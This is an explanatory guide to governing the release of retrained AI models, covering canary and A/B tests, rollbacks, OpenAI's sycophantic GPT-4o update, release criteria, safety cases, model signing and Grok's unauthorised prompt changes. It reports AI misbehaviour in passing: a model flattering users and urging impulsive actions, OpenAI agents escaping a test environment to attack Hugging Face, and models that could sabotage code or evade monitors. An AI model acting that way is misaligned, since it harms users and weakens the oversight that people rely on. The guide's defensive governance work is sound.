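An *A/B test* also assigns customers to the two models at random, but its main purpose is to measure whether the change delivers the improvement the team wanted. It usually needs more customers than a canary release, so it makes sense to run it afterwards. Suppose the assistant hands 25% of conversations to staff and the team hopes to reduce this to 23%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 7,200 conversations with each model. If it split customers evenly, it would reach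 that number in four or five days, but it should still run the test for the full week. Detecting a reduction of half a percentage point would take about 117,000 conversations with each model, or more than two months.

The result also depends on the measure. Handovers may fall only because the new model gives more wrong answers confidently, and customers may not notice the errors until their refund fails to arrive. Customers may also prefer a model that flatters them, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. The company should check the accuracy of a sample of answers from both groups before it counts fewer handovers as an improvement.

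### What a rollback can undo

Stopping rules only help if the company can act on them quickly. If it has shut down the servers that ran the old model, restarting them may take hours, so it should keep enough of them ready until the release is complete. It should also practise switching back. Some customers will be mid-conversation when it switches. *Statement 35* advises Australian agencies to set up their servers so that active requests can finish during an update, which would work for a rollback too. But if the candidate is leaking data, the company should cut those conversations off.

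Agencies also have to understand what happens if an AI model updates automatically, including how to turn off these updates. Otherwise, the version an agency wants to return to may no longer be available.

A rollback doesn't recover refunds the candidate has already paid or emails it has already sent. If the assistant keeps notes about customers, the old model may also go on using false notes the candidate wrote. The company should label every payment, message and note with the model version that produced it, so that staff can find and correct the candidate's mistakes.

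### Faults in the serving software

In August and September 2025, three faults made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers even though nobody had retrained them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces all three to the software that runs the models.

The first bug began on August 5, when Anthropic's system started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests until August 29, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made it far more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. Around 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users were affected much more than others.

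The second fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on some servers on August 25. It occasionally gave high probabilities to words that rarely belonged in the answer, so an English reply might contain Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic rolled back the change on September 2.

The third, and the hardest to find, was in the code that picks each word from the model's probabilities. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable word, so it added a workaround. In late August 2025, it rewrote this code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on factors such as how many requests the server was processing together and whether debugging tools were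 on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations, and releases them to small canary groups first. These checks missed all three faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different hardware, so users' reports didn't suggest a single cause. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, which protected users but slowed the investigation.

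The support company's canary would have missed the first fault as well. Suppose 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers and complaints about those answers rise from 5% to 30%. The overall complaint rate would rise by only 0.2 percentage points, well below even the final limit of 0.8. To find such a fault, a company has to compare results by server type and regularly run the same fixed prompts on every group of servers. Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working software from broken software, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

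In spring 2026, Anthropic's checks again missed faults outside the model. The bug that made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One, which changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers have. For any change that might make the model less capable, it is also adding gradual releases and soak periods, in which the change stays in limited use for a set time before wider release.

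## Making the release decision

By the end of a staged release, the support company has mixed results. The candidate hands over fewer cases to staff, but it fails 30 prompts that the current model passed, its complaint rate is 0.2 points higher, and one tester finds its answers cold. Someone has to decide which of these results can stop the release, and who may approve it anyway. OpenAI faced a similar choice in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o had good test figures but some testers were vaguely uneasy about it. OpenAI relied on the figures, released the update, and had to withdraw it within days.

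### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that when the company updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, it usually tested many small training adjustments separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated that model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

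One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In reinforcement learning, a model's score can combine several signals with different weights, so adding one reduces the influence of the others. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that each pass when tested alone can fail when combined. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a flattering answer loses 0.30 points on the primary signal, and each of three changes adds back 0.12 points. With any one change, flattery still lowers the model's score by 0.18 points, but with all three it raises the score by 0.06.

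Tests of the separate changes would not reveal this, so OpenAI depended on its tests of the combined model. Its offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Experienced staff also talked to each model before launch, in what OpenAI called "vibe checks". Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, but some said this one felt slightly off.

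OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI says such tests use measures that include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A good result therefore partly showed that the training had worked as designed.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

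OpenAI promised six changes to its process:

- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and let problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good.
- In some cases, it would add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try the model and give direct feedback.
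- It would give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing.
- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would better evaluate whether models follow its Model Spec, the document that describes how they should behave.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process, and the GPT-5 system card from August 2025 includes one. The company has also widened its offline testing with a deployment simulation that measures several kinds of dishonesty before release. The first promise matters most, but it is the hardest for outsiders to check because a cancelled launch usually leaves no public trace. An exception came in September 2026, when OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over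 safety concerns*, OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". This is good evidence that safety findings can stop a launch at OpenAI, but it doesn't show whether the unease of a few testers would be enough.

### Which findings should stop a release

In spring 2025, OpenAI's launch-blocking safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch. A model could therefore do badly on the honesty tests and still be released. Neither group included a test for sycophancy.

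A blocking criterion works best if the company can measure it reliably and would really keep the old model over it. Vague signals don't meet that standard, but ignoring them is a mistake too. Suppose 5% of candidates have a serious fault in their behaviour, and that expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. After an uneasy report, the chance of a fault is

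(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24%

Good A/B results normally lower the chance that a model is faulty, but the chance stays at 24% if users like a flattering model as much as a sound one, because both are then equally likely to get good results. If a faulty release would cost the support company $100,000, releasing at once has an expected cost of $24,000. A week's investigation that costs $5,000 is worthwhile if it has more than about a one-in-five chance of finding a fault when there is one.

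So a vague concern should buy time for a better test. The support company could write its rules like this before testing begins:

| Finding | Consequence | Who may overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmed leak of a customer's data | The release stops until the team has fixed and retested the model | Nobody |
| Refund accuracy may have fallen by more than the agreed margin | The release stops | A senior manager outside the team, in writing |
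| Two testers independently find the answers "off" | The release waits up to a week while testers turn the complaint into a test | The same manager, in writing |
| Answers are no shorter than before | The team weighs this against the other results | No permission needed |

The one-week limit in the third rule makes a hold easier to tolerate, so the company can give more people the power to impose one. If five people each had an unlimited veto instead, and each independently and wrongly objected to 5% of good candidates, together they would block 23% of good candidates (1 − 0.95⁵). Managers would soon look for ways around the vetoes.

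Companies also have to write their release criteria before they have a model that the criteria would hold back. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1, 2026, that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

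OpenAI's framework set no specific safeguards for Critical models, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's corporate restructuring. OpenAI had meant to update the framework before any model reached that level. The campaign argues that the company instead improvised the safeguards for Astra. OpenAI did slow Astra's training while it strengthened them, which is much better than continuing at the same pace. Even so, a company that writes the standard while judging the model can unintentionally fit one to the other.

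### Writing down an overruled concern

When a manager overrules an objection, the support company should record the candidate model's hash, the test results, the objection in the objector's own words, and the manager's name and reason. The most useful entry is a prediction of what staff will see if the objector is right, along with when someone will check for it.

For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI might have written in such a record that testers disliked the tone, that it launched because users liked the model, and that staff would read 200 conversations a day to check for excessive agreement. This would have taken little effort and given those staff something specific to look for on the first day. After a few years, a company can also use these records to count how often overruled objections were right. If three in ten were right, managers are overruling objections too readily when the fault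 would do much more harm than a delay.

The default also matters because people often have to decide before the evidence is complete. In summer 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Not For Private Gain reports that, on June 27, OpenAI staff traced the agents' suspicious behaviour to this evaluation but saw no need to halt it. After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later.

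OpenAI has since reversed the default for its most serious alerts, so that someone now has to make the case for continuing rather than for stopping. As OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains, automated monitors alert the safety, security and research teams to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring takes a lot of computing, roughly 20% of the amount used for the inference it covers.

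### Who decides at the large developers

OpenAI bases decisions about dangerous capabilities on two reports. A Capabilities Report assesses whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, and a Safeguards Report describes the protections and how well they work. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews both and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Senior leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, so the group cannot block a release on its own. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

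*All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* compares this with the published plans of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Once a model reaches a certain level of capability, Anthropic's plan requires an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them. High-risk cases go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. At Google DeepMind, a test result that reaches an "alert threshold" leads to a response plan, which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" then approve. The plan names three councils as examples, joined by "and/or", so outsiders can't tell in advance which of them would have to approve a response plan.

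On paper, Anthropic's arrangement gives the biggest role of the three to people who don't profit from a release. But all three are aimed mainly at severe dangers. An update that makes a model flatter people would probably never reach the top committees, so most changes to deployed models depend on ordinary product managers and the company's rules for them.

Anthropic also recently made a decision of this kind before training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had decided to require better alignment and better security for the weights than it had at the time. No incident prompted the delay.

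OpenAI made a similar decision in August. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and on August 18 it said that its largest planned run would stay on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment. According to Not For Private Gain, the company restarted that run on August 28. Ten days is a short time to gather new evidence about alignment, although OpenAI had started the work earlier.

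### Safety cases and staged reviews

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case must argue explicitly that the test results are good enough, whereas a test report lists the results and leaves the reader to judge them.

The support company's safety case might start with the claim that the candidate is safe enough to answer customers' questions about orders and refunds. It would break that into smaller claims, such as that the candidate rarely reveals one customer's data to another. The evidence might be that 20,000 replayed messages produced no leaks, which is still consistent with up to 15 leaks a month. The company could write "0 leaks found" in a test report, but in a safety case it has to argue that up to 15 leaks a month would be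 acceptable, find stronger evidence, or change the design so that the assistant can open only the records of the customer it is talking to. The last option is usually best because the argument then depends on access controls that engineers can check directly.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed extending this approach to model training. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. For now, it proposes requiring structured documentation, which is an easier standard to meet.

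In November, OpenAI set out two reviews, one before a model moves from research to staff use and another before it moves from staff use to public release. During research, the main protection is an isolated environment. Before and during staff use, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. For public release, OpenAI adds protection against large-scale misuse.

This sequence makes sense because internal and public use carry different risks. A model that writes convincing phishing emails is more dangerous when millions of strangers can use it than when only a few thousand employees can. But one that quietly sabotages code may do more damage inside the company, where it could work on its successor or on the software that monitors it. A single check before public release would come too late for that risk. The legal position is less strict. OpenAI's compliance framework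 applies to models it has released and covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

The team that writes a safety case usually wants the release, and a long document with many references can persuade a tired committee even if it is wrong. The support company could ask someone outside the team to write the best case against release, and have the manager read both. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues against relying on such judgements to control the pace of AI development. He thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature, and would rather limit the computing power that developers can use for AI research. Such a limit is easier to check, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular retrained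 model should replace the current one.

### Commercial pressure and the power to delay

People who decide on releases also know the consequences of a delay. In 2025, The Decoder, a news site, noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness at OpenAI, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automated tests run faster than people do, so he may be right, but in April 2025 the automated tests looked good while human testers noticed that something seemed wrong.

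Competition can affect the criteria as well as the timetable. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed. If several developers adopted such a clause, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

OpenAI's board committee is meant to resist this pressure. Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware allow it to require safeguards or halt a release. They also require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally requested a delay twice. Its requests for more information had also delayed other models, and Kolter reported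 no pushback when it used its authority.

This is the best public evidence that a safety committee at a large AI developer has slowed releases. The testimony leaves out which models were involved, how long the delays lasted and what the committee was worried about. Not For Private Gain, which quotes it, also points out that the committee consists of part-time board members and that there is no public sign of dedicated staff. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board. A part-time committee that depends on the company for its information can stop a release that looks dangerous from that information, but it will have trouble noticing risks the information leaves out.

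### Outside reviewers

Outsiders who test a model before release can provide only part of the evidence needed for the decision. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 they examined abilities such as deception and cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. But someone who only sends prompts to a model can't tell whether the developer's monitoring works or whether staff ignore its alerts.

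METR, an independent evaluation group, tried a deeper kind of review. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a month-long pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

Embedded assessors would do this continuously, with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the governance research group GovAI, recommends that they start with how developers monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. It also recommends that they publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear route for raising urgent concerns.

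Developers have begun to try this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors, with rules for disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has started too, and proposes requiring such access by law.

Access alone, however, does not let assessors block a release. OpenAI released one Astra model and withheld the next within the same month, so a quarterly report could easily arrive after the decision it was about. Assessors invited by a developer also have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Amodei's proposal partly addresses these problems by giving the government power, through a defined procedure, to block both the public release and internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports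 that power despite his doubts about the judgements behind it, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

### A minimum testing period

A fixed waiting period takes the decision of how soon to stop testing away from people under pressure. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes such a wait before a developer's own staff can use a model. A legislature would initially set the wait at 10 days and might later raise it to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to find, such as faults that appear only in long tasks or in large groups of agents.

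The developer would save versions of the model throughout training and send the hash of each to an auditor. Until the waiting period for a version had passed, staff could use it only for safety testing, though the developer could continue to train it. annawang rejects a stricter rule that would also delay the training of the next version, because it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

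The rule would cover a family of models once any version became substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. It would exempt harmless models by setting a minimum level of capability. The support company's fine-tunes and most of Cursor's five-hourly updates would therefore not have to wait, unless one made the model much more capable. Somebody would still have to measure whether a model was substantially more capable. annawang suggests a penalty for developers who wrongly claim that a model isn't covered.

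In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named version early, but only to respond to a specific incident, such as a harmful model that a newly corrected version could counter. The legislature or standards body would then have to confirm or revoke the permission. The exception is necessary because a delay also holds up repairs, and it is narrow enough that a developer could not easily use it to get ahead of a rival.

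Later that month, Amodei proposed a longer wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve future models. Anthropic committed to a 14-day version as an experiment. The wait is meant to give testers time and to slow the cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems.

The wait slows development less than its length might suggest, because staff keep working with the previous model. If a developer files a new version every week and the wait is 60 days, the newest version its staff can use is always between 60 and 67 days old. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that such a wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation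 of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

Critics therefore mostly object that the wait is too short to help much. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before the most dangerous capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock find that this proposal would not provide that much time.

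AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, summarises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that the 60 days should begin only when the public gets the model. Patel reasons that if a developer isn't confident enough to give a model to customers, it should certainly not use the model to build its successor. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would restrict developers' internal research to publicly released models, which would also let outsiders see how capable the models used in that research are.

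Public use reveals faults quickly, as when GPT-4o's users exposed its sycophancy within two days. But some models are more dangerous in public than inside a company, for instance because criminals could use them to hack into hospitals' computers. Patel's rule would give a developer a reason to release such a model sooner, to start the waiting period.

A waiting period also gives no protection against a fault that nobody tests for. OpenAI could have run its 2025 offline evaluations on the GPT-4o update for 90 days and still found nothing wrong, since none of them measured sycophancy. And because staff could use the model only for safety testing during the wait, they would be slower to find problems that appear only in ordinary work, like those OpenAI found through limited internal use of its long-horizon model. A developer could make better use of the time by having some testers do realistic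 jobs with the model in an isolated copy of the company's systems, and by investigating anything they find odd.

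## Controlling who can change the live model

A model that a manager has rejected may still reach customers if an engineer has permission to load it. Many companies have a written rule that no model goes live without approval, and trust their staff to follow it. The rule fails when somebody is in a hurry, misunderstands it or wants to break it. To enforce it, the company has to build it into the software that serves the model, so that an unapproved version won't load.

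### Separating the roles

A change involves four jobs. The proposer asks for it and often trains the candidate, the tester compares the candidate with the current model, the approver decides whether the candidate can go live, and the releaser puts it into service.

Nobody should both propose and approve the same change. Someone who has spent weeks on a candidate model wants it to succeed and, when reviewing it, will tend to overlook the same faults they missed while building it. The proposer can run tests too, but someone else should run the tests that can block a release. Otherwise the approver will see only the results the proposer chose to report. The person who administers the serving system should not approve releases either, because they could then release any change without anyone else's agreement.

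A company with only three suitable people can have one propose and train changes, another test and approve them, and the third maintain the servers. Software can release the approved changes, since that step requires no judgement.

Large developers give some of these jobs to committees. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) names Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. It also describes launch reviews for applications built on the models.

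Requiring two approvers also protects against stolen passwords. Suppose ten people at the support company can each approve a release alone, and each has a 2% chance per year of losing control of their account. The chance that an attacker can approve a release is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. If every release needs two approvers, the attacker needs at least two accounts, and the chance falls to 1.6%. This assumes the thefts are independent. They aren't if one administrator can reset everybody's password, because an attacker then needs only that administrator's account.

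### How a serving system rejects an unapproved version

The technical chain starts with a hash, often computed with SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Because a model consists of many files, the company writes a *manifest*, a list of every file with its hash, and then hashes the manifest. Altering a single weight changes one file's hash and therefore the manifest's. The manifest should also list any adapter, the system prompt, the tool definitions and the serving settings, so that a check of the whole manifest would catch an engineer who attaches an unapproved adapter to unchanged base weights.

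Some parts of the system change too often for this process. A returns-policy page, for example, may need correcting the same day. The company can therefore give its documents a separate manifest and a quicker approval, and still load only approved copies.

The hash then goes into the *model registry*, which records each model version's origin, test results and approval status. Because the test results are linked to the hash rather than to a name such as "support-v12", nobody can attach them to another file without detection.

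Next, two people sign a statement approving the version. Each has a secret private key and a public key that anyone can use to check their signatures. Software produces a signature from the private key and a hash of the statement. The check succeeds only if the signature came from the matching private key and nobody has altered the statement since. The statement should specify the permitted use as well as the version, such as "this version may serve 10% of customers for 14 days". Otherwise, somebody could take an approval meant for a shadow run and use it for a full release.

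Before the serving system loads a version, it checks that:

- the files have the hash in the registry;
- the registry shows a pass on every blocking criterion for that hash;
- two different people have signed, both are on the current list of approvers, and neither proposed the change;
- the approval covers this use and nobody has withdrawn it or let it expire.

If any check fails, the current model keeps running. The system should also reject a new version when it can't reach the registry. Each server needs a local copy of the current model's signed approval. Without one, servers that restart during a registry outage couldn't confirm that the model is approved, and the whole assistant could go offline.

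None of this works if engineers can copy files straight onto the servers. The checked route has to be the only one.

### Standards for signatures and origin

Companies can use existing software to sign their models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, that signs and verifies models of any format and size. OpenSSF has since turned the tool's signature format into a standard, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). According to OpenSSF, signing matters partly because the team that trains a foundation model usually isn't the one that deploys it. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, have adopted the format.

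A company can use its own keys with the tool or use Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to a login account. The example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the person verifying a model to state whose signature to expect and which login provider confirms that identity. Both are needed because a serving system that checks only whether a signature is valid will accept a model signed by anyone with an account.

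OMS covers who signed a model and whether its files have changed since. Another standard, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), covers how a file was made. ralphbean's *OMS model signature and other attestations*, on GitHub, distinguishes both from a third kind of record, the bill of materials, which lists the datasets, base models and other components. All three can use the same underlying format, so one program can check them together.

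SLSA's build levels describe how far a record of origin can be trusted. At Level 1, the record exists. At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it. At Level 3, the service also keeps the signing key out of reach of the job it is running, so a user can't forge the record from inside the job. SLSA has separate levels for source code, and the highest requires two trusted people to agree to each change. One of them can be the author, which is a reasonable standard for the support company's Level 1 prompt edits. For retrained weights, the company should require two people besides the author.

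These levels come from ordinary software, where an auditor can often repeat a build and get an identical file. Repeating a training run usually gives slightly different weights, because the order in which GPUs add numbers affects the rounding. A model auditor therefore has to trust the training platform's record more than a software auditor would. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) aims more broadly for tamper-proof records of both the model and the information about it.

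Records of origin also help when releases are too frequent for people to approve each one. For example, Cursor's managers could approve its procedure for retraining the model every five hours. If they did, the training platform could sign a record that it had run that exact procedure, and the serving system could accept any version that had such a record and passed its tests. Two people would then need to sign only when the procedure changed.

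A signature shows who approved a version of a model but not whether that version is safe. OpenAI knowingly approved its sycophantic GPT-4o update, so the update could have had every required signature. Users still need to scan signed models, because someone can sign a file that already contains malicious code. HiddenLayer, a security firm that helped lead the signing project, raises this issue.

### The support company's change record

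For the fine-tune on past conversations, the registry might hold the following record.

| Field | Entry | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Shorter answers and fewer handovers; Level 2; proposed by the support team | Who wanted the change, and what they hoped to improve before they saw any results |
| Training data | Hash of the cleaned file, with 19,600 conversations left | Which file the team used |
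| Origin | Training platform's signature over the base model, data hash, code and settings | The platform made the candidate from these inputs |
| Candidate | One hash for the weights, prompt, tools and serving settings | Which version the rest of the record is about |
| Tests | 44 failures in 2,000, against 40; upper limit 0.8 points, margin 1 point; signed by the tester | The tester reported these results for this version |
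| Objection | One tester finds the answers cold | The approvers could see the complaint |
| Approvals | Security lead and head of quality; 10% of customers for 14 days | Two people accepted this version for this use |
| Release log | Time, servers and hash loaded | Which version the serving system loaded |
| Rollback | Hash of the current model with its prompt and tools | Which version to restore |

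Each entry in the record proves less than it may seem to. The data hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, but not that the team removed every customer's address. The tester's signature doesn't show that the grading was right, so the company should keep the models' answers for somebody else to regrade. Anyone who finds a mistake in the record should add a correction and leave the original entry in place.

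The approval expires after 14 days. To release the candidate to all customers, the company needs two new signatures on a statement that includes the canary release's results, such as a complaint rate 0.2 points higher. If nobody signs, the serving system returns everyone to the current model.

### The Grok incidents of 2025

One version of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025, it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions.

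VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's explanation. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, somebody made an unauthorised change to the prompt for Grok's reply bot, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but it "was circumvented in this incident". The company didn't explain how. Evidently the live bot could run a prompt that no reviewer had approved, so staff were supposed to follow the review process but the serving system didn't enforce it.

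xAI reversed the change and promised three things. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review, and, as Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized* reports, set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock. Only the second would have prevented the change. The other two help people notice a bad prompt after it goes live.

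According to All Global News' *XAI on Grok's White Genocide Claims*, this was the second time xAI had publicly blamed an unauthorised change. In February, the company said an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic messages. xAI apologised and traced the behaviour to a software update, live for about 16 hours, that had unintentionally added old instructions to the bot's prompt. It said the underlying language model was not the cause. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), on Senator John Hickenlooper's website, asked xAI which checks it had actually put in place since May. Even a strict check on edits to the prompt file might not have helped in July, because the extra instructions came from other software.

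A check on the weights alone would have found nothing wrong in either May or July, so prompts and settings need the same hashes, signatures and automatic refusals as weights. The hash has to cover the full instructions the model receives, including everything the surrounding software adds. The support company could have the serving system assemble a request with an empty customer message, hash the result and compare it with the approved hash.

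Publishing a prompt is useful but doesn't prove that the live system uses it. The published instructions that Newsday quotes include "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." Adding or deleting one such sentence takes a few seconds and could affect answers on almost any political subject.

### Emergency changes

Strict release controls can delay an urgent repair, such as the prompt change OpenAI made the night before it rolled back the sycophantic GPT-4o. A company needs to be able to act that quickly without leaving a permanent way to bypass those controls.

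The support company could let any on-call engineer, acting alone, turn off a tool, send all conversations to human agents, or return to an earlier approved version. Each of these actions either reduces what the assistant can do or restores something that people have already reviewed. OpenAI similarly limited what its models could do after they attacked Hugging Face, immediately pausing some model runs in its research clusters, including runs that could execute code.

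Writing a new prompt at 3 a.m. is riskier, because the engineer may cause a second fault while fixing the first. The company should still require a few minutes of safety tests and approval from a second person, who could be any approver on call. The approval should expire after 24 hours. If nobody renews it, the serving system should go back to the last approved version without the fault that caused the emergency, or switch to human agents if there isn't one.

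Within two working days of an emergency change, someone who took no part in it should check whether the emergency was real, how the fix affected the model's other behaviour, and whether anyone used the opportunity to make unrelated changes. The team then removes the change or puts it through the normal review. Managers should also count emergencies. Five in a month would suggest that either the product is unstable or people are using the emergency process to get changes released faster.

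Rolling back to an old version can also be a risk. Suppose testers discover that last year's assistant leaks addresses. Its signatures remain valid, so the company has to withdraw that version's approval in the registry. Otherwise, someone could put it back into use.

### People who control the gate

An administrator may be able to add names to the list of approvers, switch off the signature check or edit the log. Two-person approval gives little protection if one person can do any of these things.

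The company should therefore treat the gate's settings as part of the live system. Changing the list of approvers or the checking software should require two signatures, neither from the administrator making the change. The company should copy the log to a store that the administrators can't edit, and switching off a check should alert someone outside their team. Every few months, the company can also test the gate by trying to load a harmless unsigned version of the model. If it loads, the gate is broken, even if its settings look correct.

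In its May 2026 governance framework, OpenAI says it screens and trains employees and contractors, monitors for unusual activity, and protects unreleased weights with measures such as multi-party approval and detailed logs. But these are mainly defences against theft, and the framework doesn't specify how many people must approve a change to a live model's prompt.

The framework also sets out how it can be changed. Certain senior staff, including the Safety Advisory Group and the chief information security officer, can propose changes, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents material changes to a board committee "for oversight" and publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. Outsiders can therefore see when the company relaxes a rule, but they may not find out until a month later.

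Technical controls are weakest against a chief executive who orders two employees to sign. Choosing approvers who report to different managers makes this harder, and so does keeping a record that the board can read. But if the person giving the order can also dismiss both approvers and the administrator, the company needs a board that is willing to intervene.

### Changes made by AI agents

AI agents now write much of the software around models and do some of the work on the models themselves. AI generates 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents at the lab use an undisclosed share of its computing power to choose and run experiments for the next Gemini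 model.

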